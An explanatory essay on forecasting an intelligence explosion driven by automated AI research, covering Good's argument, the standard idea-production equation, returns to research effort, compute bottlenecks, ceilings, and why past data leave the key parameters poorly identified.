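# Forecasting the effects of an intelligence explosion when key variables are unknown

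## What an intelligence explosion is and what a forecast of it depends on

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress that would occur if AI systems did most of the research that improves AI. The policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as compressing years of advances into months or less. Nobody has seen one, so forecasters have to reason from a model of how AI research works. They need to estimate whether an explosion will occur, when it would start, how fast it would run, where it would stop and how it would affect the world outside the laboratories. These estimates depend on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

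### Good's argument and the loop it describes

The term "intelligence explosion" and the classic argument for it come from the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that if people built a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity, it could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and spells out a step that Good left implicit. The process repeats, with each system building a successor that is better at building systems than it is. Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would devise.

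The word "unquestionably" is too strong, because each machine may improve on the last by less and less. If the second system were 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, and each later gain half the one before, no system would ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow even if AI can do all the research, because ideas may become harder to find or some scarce input may limit the pace of improvement.

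Current accounts of the loop require only AI systems good enough to add to the research workforce, rather than Good's single machine that beats everyone at everything. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems enlarging the effective workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. The initial jump could be huge. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing hardware to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), while a model working on a research task of up to eight hours generates about 500,000. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems do, and it doesn't measure how much 20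 million researchers could usefully do at once.

The loop can also run through hardware, with AI designing better chips, but factories take years to build, whereas a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately. This is why people pay attention to a software-driven explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code drive progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The obstacles to it are diminishing returns, limits on compute (computing hardware and its use) and data, research tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as long training runs.

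A forecast depends heavily on how much of the research AI does. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. If Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its time and produces its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible feedback loop. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement, and Good's argument starts well past that point.

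Bostrom's chapter also sorts take-offs, meaning the course of AI capabilities once AI reaches human level, into slow ones that last decades or centuries, moderate ones that last months or years, and fast ones that last minutes to days. His formula for the speed divides the effort put into improving the system by the system's resistance to improvement. As the summary notes, this is true by definition, so a forecast of the speed depends on what one assumes about the effort and the resistance.

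### Explosion, self-sustaining acceleration and infinity

Authors attach the phrase "intelligence explosion" to different events, and evidence for one of them can be poor evidence for another.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI driving progress so fast that years of advances happen within months. Their definition doesn't require progress to follow a particular curve, and it allows for the process to end. They admit that nobody has yet turned this definition into a precise test.

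Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI systems can by themselves keep speeding up AI progress, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The definition does not specify how large the speed-up must be. A rise in the growth rate from 50 to 51 per cent a year on fixed inputs would count, though few people would call it an explosion.

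The same paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for the much stricter case where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. People who use equations with this property expect them to stop matching reality before that date, but hope they will fit well for a while first.

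Acceleration can also continue forever without reaching infinity on any date. In Ord's simplest example, a quantity A grows at a rate of A·log(A). It eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite at every moment. A one-off speed-up is harder to classify. If AI made all research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed at ten, each year would bring a decade of progress, but the underlying shape of the curve would not change. Forecasters need to distinguish the two cases because forecasting a one-off speed-up requires evidence about how productive AI makes researchers, while forecasting self-sustaining acceleration requires evidence about how that productivity changes as AI improves. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion in their sense. It is not sufficient, because it could be too slow, or stop too soon, to compress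 years of progress into months.

### The standard model

Most formal work on the question borrows an equation from the economics of growth, where Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to allow for ideas that get harder to find. In words, software improves faster when more research effort goes into it, though twice the effort need not mean twice the pace, and every improvement alters the difficulty of the next. In symbols:

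dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is effective research effort, whether from people or machines. The exponent λ gives the returns to adding researchers. It is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or cannot split up the problem.

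The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of software quality, A^(−β) · E^λ. If β = 0, a team of fixed size could keep up the same percentage growth forever, while if β = 1, each doubling of software quality halves the team's growth rate. When β is above 0, the company must keep hiring to hold growth steady, and software quality then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

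Full automation changes the problem, because E now depends on A. Chan and colleagues work through two ways in which it could. If software advances make models cheaper to run, a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If the advances make models cheaper to train, the developer gets better researchers instead of more of them, and has to assume that effective research effort grows in proportion to the gain in quality. The authors call that assumption potentially questionable. In both cases E = kA, with k a constant, and substitution gives

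dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

so that the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β). Three outcomes are possible.

- r below 1 (λ smaller than β): the growth rate falls as software improves. AI does all the research, and progress still slows down.
- r equal to 1: the larger workforce exactly offsets the harder ideas, and growth continues at a constant percentage rate.
- r above 1: each doubling of software quality arrives sooner than the last, for as long as r stays above 1.

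With β at 1, for instance, a λ of 0.8 makes each doubling take 15 per cent longer than the one before, and a λ of 1.2 makes it take 13 per cent less time. If r stayed above 1, this equation would also send A to infinity at a finite date. That is one reason people treat self-sustaining acceleration and infinite growth as the same thing, though under other equations one can occur without the other.

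r settles only the direction. The strength of the acceleration depends on the gap λ−β, so two fields with the same r of 1.5 can behave quite differently: with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2 a doubling of A raises the growth rate by 7 per cent, and with λ = 1.5 and β = 1 it raises it by 41 per cent. (Readers who go on to Ord should know that he writes r for the exponent 1+λ−β, a different quantity whose threshold also happens to be 1.)

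The loop is weaker before full automation, because people still do much of the research. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in A adds only s per cent to research effort. Progress then accelerates only if s times r exceeds 1, so at s = 0.5 an r of 1.9 would fall short. Cunningham and colleagues generalise this condition by tracing every route by which better algorithms lead to the discovery of still better ones. They multiply the elasticities along each route, add the products and check whether the total exceeds 1. On their rough calibration it does not yet, though the loop seems to be strengthening.

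By late 2026 AI research was somewhere in this middle range. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them, and by Anthropic's own figures they completed about a quarter of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. They still needed people to step in. OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

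### What a forecaster would need to know

The equation has two exponents. A forecast needs more than that, because the standard model leaves several things out or holds them fixed.

| Unknown | In plain terms | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | How many times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort | Whether fully automated research speeds up or slows down |
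| Substitution of labour for compute (σ) | How easily more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments | Whether millions of automated researchers get more done or wait for machines |
| Share of research that AI can automate, and how soon | Which tasks AI can do as well as people at the same cost, and when | When the loop becomes strong, and whether a few human tasks hold it back |
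| Generation time | The time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build | How fast gains can compound |
| Ceiling on progress | How far AI can improve before it meets physical, computational or data limits | How long an acceleration lasts and how capable AI is when it ends |
| Conversion of capability into effects | How much a gain in capability changes medicine, the economy or the balance of power, and with what delay | What the explosion does to the world |

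Compute is on the list because researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a software-driven explosion adds few new chips for running them. Chan and colleagues say they leave compute out of their equation for simplicity.

The equation also omits generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes, because it treats improvement as continuous. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the lithography that prints today's most advanced chips, to months for better pretraining, to seconds for a change in the software that surrounds a model. Frontier training runs can last three months or more. A developer can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but nobody knows how much progress this allows.

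An explosion has a ceiling because r must eventually drop below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come before that. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until it reached perfect reasoning. It might stall at the limit of what neural networks can do, or for lack of training data, and two explosions might end with systems of very different ability.

The last row of the table depends partly on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to find better algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The loop requires only the narrow ones. A system could become superb at optimising training code, where a computer can check the result, and remain mediocre at work whose quality is hard to judge.

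These quantities also interact. A high r has little effect if σ is low and a shortage of chips limits experiments, and a short generation time has little effect if the ceiling is low. The forecast could therefore still be very uncertain even with good estimates of three or four of them.

### The argument for unpredictability

From these unknowns one can build an argument that nobody can forecast an intelligence explosion, or its effects, with any precision.

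Premise 1 is that outcomes are highly sensitive to a few parameters. When r is near 1, a small change in λ or β determines whether progress fades or keeps accelerating.

The second premise is that existing data are not enough to estimate those parameters precisely. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits the feedback into two channels, cheaper AI and more capable AI, and its 95 per cent interval for the returns in each channel runs from well below 1 to well above 1.

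The third premise is that the equations themselves are uncertain. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about their form, no measurement over a limited stretch of progress can confirm or rule out growth towards infinity.

How AI capabilities would translate into real-world effects is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues take the dangers very seriously, but they acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

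Conclusion: Any honest forecast of an intelligence explosion and its effects has to cover a very wide range of outcomes.

Premises 1 and 2 are a problem for forecasters only in combination, when the outcome depends steeply on a parameter they don't know. Premise 3 would still apply if they had perfect measurements of λ and β, since an equation that fits the past may fail at speeds nobody has observed. Premise 4 would be a problem even if they knew the whole future course of AI capabilities.

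This conclusion concerns how wide a range of outcomes a forecast should cover. It does not imply that an explosion is probable or improbable, or that all outcomes are equally likely. Ord has doubts about measurement but still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

All four premises can be challenged. If the true r were 3, forecasters could measure it with modest errors and still safely predict that progress would accelerate under full automation, barring bottlenecks, though they would not know the date or the ceiling. Premise 2 describes the current data, which AI companies could improve by publishing more. Against premise 3, one can reply that an equation with a limited range is still useful inside that range, and Ord agrees. The slow steps that premise 4 relies on could make some effects easier to predict. If a factory takes two years to build however clever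 its designer is, a forecaster can rule out any output from a new one before then.

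## How small differences in one parameter lead to very different outcomes

The first premise of the argument for unpredictability is that outcomes are highly sensitive to a few parameters. The most discussed is r, the returns to research effort. A worked calculation in the supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper makes it possible to measure how much outcomes depend on r.

### From today's pace to ten times as fast

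The calculation starts at the moment of full automation, when research effort grows in proportion to software quality A, and the growth rate of A varies as A^(λ−β). Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three subfields of AI research. That puts r at 1.39 and the gap λ−β at 0.39. (The decimals match only because β is so close to 1.)

Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. The 4.5 months come from a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. The authors round this up to nine doublings and add up the series:

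4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Progress would then be ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at the present pace would take about five weeks.

The estimate assumes that r stays constant and leaves out limits on compute and data, so real progress could be slower. It also starts from today's pace and assumes no immediate gain from adding millions of automated researchers, so real progress could instead be faster.

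The value of λ is odd by the standards of the theory. Ord restricts λ to 1 or less, whereas a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6. The size of λ affects the answer even if r is right, through the gap λ−β. If we keep r at 1.39 but set λ to 1, the wait for tenfold speed grows from 17 months to 23. With λ at 0.5 it is 44 months. (These two figures are arithmetic from the same model, not published estimates.)

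### The same calculation with other values of r

To see what r does on its own, hold β at 1.01 and let λ change. Since λ = rβ, the gap λ−β equals β(r−1), and each doubling takes q = 2^(−β(r−1)) times as long as the one before. The first n doublings together take

4.5 × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q) months.

Over those n doublings the growth rate rises by a factor of 1/q^n. Tenfold speed therefore means q^n = 0.1, whatever r is, and the top of the fraction becomes 4.5 × 0.9 = 4.05. So

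time to tenfold speed = 4.05 / (1 − 2^(−β(r−1))) months.

The formula also works for a fractional number of doublings. Ord finds the time to reach any level of A by adding up the time each small gain takes, which gives the same formula. The figures below are calculated from it.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time to tenfold speed | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
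| 0.95 | 4% longer | never | none reaches it |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 118 months | 6 × 10^19-fold |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 60 months | 8 billion-fold |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 31 months | 89,000-fold |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 350-fold |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 9 months | 13-fold |

The central estimates for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, so the forecast runs from nine months to two and a half years, even before accounting for statistical error.

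The time needed to reach tenfold speed is much more sensitive to r when r is close to 1. Raising r from 1.05 to 1.10 brings tenfold speed forward by almost five years, while raising it from 1.85 to 1.90 brings it forward by about 11 days. Near the threshold, the wait is roughly 5.8/(r−1) months, so halving r−1 doubles the wait, and at r = 1 it becomes infinite. The wait is only proportional to the length of the first doubling. If that doubling took nine months instead of 4.5, every time in the table would double, which is a large error but one that a forecaster can bound.

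Premise 1 therefore matters only if r might be near 1, and the newest estimate is very near it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models an explosion as requiring sufficient returns from both cheaper AI and more capable AI, so the lower return decides the outcome. The central estimate of the return from cheaper AI is 1.07. In simulations that include the uncertainty in both returns, the median of the lower return is 0.99. Under the simpler formula above, progress would reach tenfold speed in about seven years at 1.07 and never at 0.99, yet the paper calls the difference between the two numbers meaningless given the quality of the data. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest progress in efficiency, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

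A small error in r that puts it on the wrong side of the threshold ruins a ten-year forecast but does only modest harm to a three-year one. After three years, software would have doubled about seven times at r = 0.95 and nine times at r = 1.05, a difference that would be hard to notice amid the usual disputes over benchmarks. After ten years, it would have doubled 19 times and 71 times respectively, if nothing else slowed progress.

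### How this differs from chaos

Chaos is sensitivity to starting conditions. A weather forecaster who knew the equations and all their parameters exactly would still fail to predict the weather more than a few weeks ahead, because two almost identical states of the atmosphere diverge until they no longer resemble each other.

In the equation for software progress, a small error in the starting level of software shifts every forecast date by the same amount. Suppose a forecaster knows λ and β but overestimates today's software quality, A, by 1 per cent. The forecast skips the time A needs to rise by that 1 per cent, which is about two days on the figures of Chan and colleagues, so it is two days early for every later level of A. The forecast is much more sensitive to the parameter, which determines how long each doubling takes compared with the one before.

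Better measurement can help more here than in a chaotic system, where reducing the error in the starting state a thousandfold extends the forecast only a limited amount. A good measurement of r could show whether progress accelerates under full automation, provided the true value were well away from 1. If it were 1.01, even an excellent study might not show whether it was above or below 1.

Chance adds some spread even when the parameters are known. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models improvements as discrete events that arrive at random moments, whereas the standard equation treats them as a smooth flow. The randomness doesn't change the threshold, but it turns the single explosion date into a range. The paper shows 1,400 simulated histories, each climbing in steps and exploding at a different time. It also proves that the relative uncertainty about the remaining time does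 not vanish as the explosion approaches. If a forecaster's error were typically a third of the wait with three years to go, it could still be a third of the wait with three months to go. For anyone planning around a date, this is a smaller problem than not knowing whether an explosion will happen at all.

### A burst of progress with r below 1

The main objection to the premise is that the speed of progress when full automation begins matters as well as whether r crosses 1. The value of r does not determine this speed, and automation could raise it enormously.

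Take λ = 0.5 and β = 0.625, so that r = 0.8 and progress must eventually fade. Suppose that AI takes over all research overnight and multiplies research effort by 100. The growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 100^0.5 = 10. From then on it varies as A^(−0.125), so each doubling of A takes 9 per cent longer than the last. After eight doublings, the growth rate has halved but is still five times what it was before automation.

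Eight doublings at the old pace of one every 4.5 months would take three years. In this example they take about five months. By the end of the first year the developer has made about five years of progress at the old pace, and the growth rate falls back to its old level only after almost four years, with ten years' worth of progress done. (These figures too are arithmetic.)

In the table's row for r = 1.2, research accelerates but starts from today's pace, and the r = 0.8 case stays ahead of it for about 33 months. Someone who knew only the two values of r would have wrongly picked r = 1.2 as the more dramatic case, at least for the period that most policymakers plan for.

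Three years of progress in five months fits the general description of an intelligence explosion but does not meet the condition of self-sustaining acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines an explosion by what happens in the long run, which excludes any temporary rise in growth. The 51 per cent of its simulations without an explosion may therefore include some in which progress becomes very fast for a while.

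To judge whether a large jump is plausible, Chan and colleagues consider the reverse case, arguing that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a similar case, an imaginary company with the same total compute as a current laboratory but fewer researchers and much less time to work. On this argument, readers who expect that company to make substantially less algorithmic progress should also expect a large number of automated researchers to make substantially more.

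I think many readers will accept the first half of that argument more readily than the second, because a laboratory could depend heavily on its present staff and still have little use for a hundred times as many. If the power law holds over the whole range, either both halves are true or neither is. For example, at λ = 0.5, a hundredth of the effort gives a tenth of the pace, and a hundred times the effort gives ten times the pace. But evidence for the second half has to come from staffing levels that no laboratory has ever had.

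The example also makes two generous assumptions, that automation is instant and that compute imposes no limit. AI will probably take over some research tasks well before others, and the tasks left to humans will then limit total output. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research output cannot exceed L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), even with unlimited automated labour, where L is the human workforce, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. At the paper's baseline of σ = 0.61, an AI that could do half the tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, and a hundredfold rise would require it to do at least 83 per cent of them. If AI takes several years to get from half the tasks to 83 per cent, output will rise gradually instead of jumping, and researchers will have used up some of the easier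 ideas before the full AI workforce is available.

Compute could do more damage. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), derive the condition for explosive growth when research uses both labour and compute for experiments, and the stock of compute is fixed. Their σ is the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs. In the notation used here:

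- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, λ > β.
- If σ equals 1, λ counts only in proportion to the weight of labour in research. With the exponents of Chan and colleagues, that weight would have to exceed 0.72.
- If σ is below 1, effective research effort has an upper bound however many automated researchers there are. An explosion then requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find, and in that case a constant human workforce could produce one without any automation.

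An upper bound on research effort also limits the burst. If the bound were four times today's effort, the hundredfold jump would shrink to fourfold and the pace would only double at λ = 0.5. So the objection is right that r below 1 does not guarantee slow progress, but the size of the burst depends on other quantities that are also uncertain. Even with no shortage of compute, a hundredfold increase in effort multiplies the pace by 4 if λ is 0.3 and by 40 if λ is 0.8, so a forecaster who sets the threshold aside still needs to estimate λ.

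### Ceilings

The second objection is that a low ceiling on progress narrows the range of outcomes. The last column of the table shows that at r = 1.05, software would have to improve by a factor of about 6 × 10^19 before progress became ten times as fast. If software can improve only a thousandfold, progress never speeds up that much, and an r slightly above 1 leads to much the same future as an r slightly below it.

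Suppose progress stops abruptly after eight doublings, a 256-fold improvement, and that β is again 1.01 with no initial jump. Software reaches this ceiling in about 41 months at r = 0.95, 32 months at r = 1.05, 17 months at r = 1.39 and 10 months at r = 1.9. The times still differ by a factor of four, but the final AI is equally good in all four cases. Without the ceiling, these values of r would lead to anything from a gradual slowdown to growth without limit.

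A real ceiling would probably slow progress before stopping it. Ord models this by subtracting a drag term from the growth equation. The drag is negligible at first and becomes large as A rises, which makes the curve S-shaped. It could arise because little room for improvement remains, or because the system has become too large and complex to improve easily, in which case progress might stall far from any optimum. Ord also distinguishes the limits of a paradigm from the limits of physics. For example, the best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.

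This objection would be stronger if anyone knew that the ceiling was low. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which simulates explosions over ranges of assumed parameters, relies on interviews to estimate how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. In a LessWrong comment, a co-author calls these estimates especially speculative. The co-author also accepts as fair the criticism that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

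An unknown ceiling matters most when r is high. At r = 1.9 the equation reaches a 256-fold improvement after about 9.6 months and a billionfold improvement about two days later, so the choice between these ceilings barely changes the date but greatly changes the resulting AI. No real research process could make that jump in two days. Ord thinks it likely that each round of improvement takes some minimum time, and that progress would settle into a very fast but steady exponential once it reached that minimum. In that case, r would still affect how soon progress reached its maximum rate, but not the maximum rate itself.

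## Why past data do not reveal the parameters

The forecast of tenfold speed in 17 months depends on two exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The second premise of the argument for unpredictability is that existing data are not enough to determine such parameters. This is partly because the records are short and patchy, and better ones would help. But even a perfect record of the past would not reveal some of the parameters.

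### Unidentifiable or just badly measured

A parameter is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. Suppose two bakers always work the same shifts. The shop's sales records show only how many loaves they bake together, so each baker's output is unidentifiable. Another ten years of such records wouldn't help, but a single week in which one baker was ill would make it possible to estimate each baker's output.

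Bad measurement is a different problem. If the till sometimes fails to record a sale, the total is wrong, but a better till would fix it. Error bars do not always show which problem is present. A statistician who assumes that both bakers are equally fast will get a precise figure for each, but only because of that assumption.

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach called partial identification for cases where data and credible assumptions narrow a quantity only to a range. Suppose 80 per cent of people answer a survey, and 60 per cent of those say yes. The share of the whole population that would say yes must lie between 48 per cent, if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, and 68 per cent, if they would all have said yes. A survey ten times as large with the same response rate would still leave a range 20 points wide. Narrowing it to a single figure requires an assumption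 about the people who didn't answer.

### Steady growth fixes only a ratio

The clearest unidentifiable quantity in this field is the split between λ and β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting the standard model to data. They write it with an extra constant θ, which sets the overall productivity of research:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

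Suppose that research effort E and software quality A have both grown at steady percentage rates, g_E and g_A. The left side is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. The boost from extra researchers has to cancel exactly the drag from harder ideas, which requires λ·g_E = β·g_A, and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

Dividing one growth rate by the other gives r, but not λ or β separately. Erdil and colleagues calculate that a forecaster needs growth data from at least three periods to find all three parameters, and more if the data are noisy. If growth were perfectly steady, even a hundred periods would be too few, because each would yield the same equation.

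Suppose software has grown 1.4 times as fast as research effort. One forecaster fits this history with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, and another with λ = 1.4 and β = 1.0. Both get r = 1.4 and reproduce every past year exactly. After full automation, however, the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β), and λ−β is 0.2 for the first forecaster and 0.4 for the second. Using the time formula from the previous section, the first expects progress to be ten times as fast after about 31 months, and the second after about 17. Software would by then be 100,000 times better than today's in the first forecast and about 320 times better in the second.

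A break in the steady growth would help distinguish between possible parameter values. The model implies that if a company whose software quality doubles every 4.5 months held its research effort constant for a year, its growth rate would fall to 52 per cent of the starting value with β = 0.5, and to 35 per cent with β = 1.0. But AI companies have kept expanding, so past data do not show such a break.

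Manski's approach can still bound the forecast without such a break. Suppose r is known to be exactly 1.4, and λ is assumed to lie between 0.3 and 1 because researchers duplicate some, but not all, of each other's work. The time to tenfold speed then lies between about 23 and 70 months. The 17-month forecast falls outside this range because it requires a λ of 1.4. Someone who finds 0.3 too pessimistic can raise it and get a narrower range, but a history of steady growth cannot show whether the higher bound is correct.

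### Estimates of r

The ratio itself is identifiable in principle, so here the main problem is measurement. A forecaster needs to know how fast research effort grew and how fast software improved, and both are hard to observe.

Erdil and colleagues give an example from economics of how hard it is to measure research effort. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors wanted to study the falling price of light, for which there is a good historical series. They gave up because they couldn't construct a matching series for the research, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The problem can be worse in software. A measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0), but Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure does.

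Outputs are no easier to measure, because nobody observes efficiency directly. Two well-known estimates of Chinese productivity growth after 1978 are 3.6 per cent a year and about zero. Dividing each by the growth of research effort would give a large return to research from the first estimate and a return of about zero from the second. Erdil and colleagues find that a seemingly small change in the model of random shocks can also substantially alter the estimates of λ, β and r.

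Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian version of these methods to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. As a proxy for research effort, they used publication records, which Chan and colleagues describe as counts of the distinct authors who had published in each field. For output, they used existing estimates of how fast training had become more efficient.

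The central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, are very uncertain. A 90 per cent credible interval has a 90 per cent probability of containing r if the model and its starting assumptions are right. For language models, this interval runs from 1.069 to 3.212, entirely above 1. In the other two fields, the intervals are 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, and both include 1. With β at 1.01, an r of 0.380 would make each doubling of software quality take 54 per cent longer than the one before, while an r of 3.212 would make it take 79 per cent less time.

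These intervals understate the problem in one respect. For each field, Ho and Whitfill had a single average rate of software progress rather than a yearly record, such as one of chess engine strength. One average can't determine two exponents, so the separate values of λ and β come largely from the prior distributions they chose. They say that the individual exponents are poorly estimated and that a λ above 1 is unrealistic. They hope to get the ratio right, but the 17-month forecast depends on more than the ratio.

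Whether the estimate of r is above or below 1 can depend on the proxy used for research inputs. For language models, counting publications gives an r comfortably above 1. Ho and Whitfill instead looked at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. They estimated that its computing budget grew at about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85 (in continuous rates, where 0.69 is a doubling), and gave compute about two thirds of the weight. Research inputs on this measure grew at about 1.15 a year, while software efficiency grew at about 1.1. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives an r of 0.96, slightly below 1.

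The figure of 1.1 for software is not well established. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year, and they range from about 1.1 to 300. Putting those extremes into the OpenAI calculation gives values of r from 0.08 to 5. Few people would defend either extreme, but the spread gives some idea of how unreliable a ratio is when its numerator is this uncertain.

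### Which way the errors push

Some errors make the published r too high to apply to a software-driven explosion. The main one arises because compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so an estimate may attribute gains to researchers when those gains also needed more compute. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower if the stock of compute were fixed or growing slowly.

To gauge how large the correction could be, Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's 2024 spending of about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. After some adjustments, they estimate that labour has about a third of the weight in research. If compute is fixed and σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is exactly 1, only that third of r counts. The central estimate of 1.9 becomes 0.63, and all the others fall below 1 too. Of the three intervals, only the one for language models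 still reaches the threshold of 1, with an upper end of about 1.07.

Other errors make the estimate of r too low. Most estimates miss part of the output because they leave out improvements made after a model's main training and in the software that lets it use tools. They may also exaggerate the growth of research effort. AI companies draw on academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. Chan and colleagues also point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case more capable AI would add more to research than a headcount implies.

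The definition of the field can raise or lower the estimate of r. Suppose software efficiency triples every year. If the number of researchers in the field also triples, r is 1. If the number only doubles under a broader definition, r is about 1.6. A narrow count often grows faster because it starts from a lower base, but a broad one includes many people whose work has no bearing on language models. Training efficiency may also be the wrong measure of output. The number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a model, and nobody knows whether the returns to research have been similar there.

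Nobody has reliably measured most of these errors, so we can't add them up and correct the estimate. An r of 1.4 may be the best single guess from publication counts, but the true value might not exceed the threshold.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

The division by three assumed a σ of 1. A lower σ puts an upper bound on research effort, but progress need not halt immediately. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula equivalent to a σ of 0.83, under which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The limit is very sensitive to σ. If labour and compute start with equal weights, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by at most 512 when σ is 0.9, 32 when it is 0.83, and 2 when it is 0.5. (These figures are also calculated, using the standard formula.)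 The post quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of the parameter that governs this limit.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to supply one from the behaviour of AI companies. The idea is that a company choosing between staff and computing will respond to their prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to staff and the company shifts heavily towards compute, the two must be good substitutes. If it hardly shifts, they aren't. In symbols,

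ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

where K is the company's research compute, H its staff, w the average wage and p the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is σ. With σ = 2, a 10 per cent rise in the relative wage raises compute per employee by about 20 per cent.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites. Research compute is the weakest series. *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

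The regression gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate compute would not prevent an explosion.

The second specification starts from the observation that research has to keep up with the models it is meant to improve. If a new method only proves itself in a run close to the size of the largest current models, then what matters is the number of such runs a company can afford, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, T. This adds a term to the equation:

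ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln(T)

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

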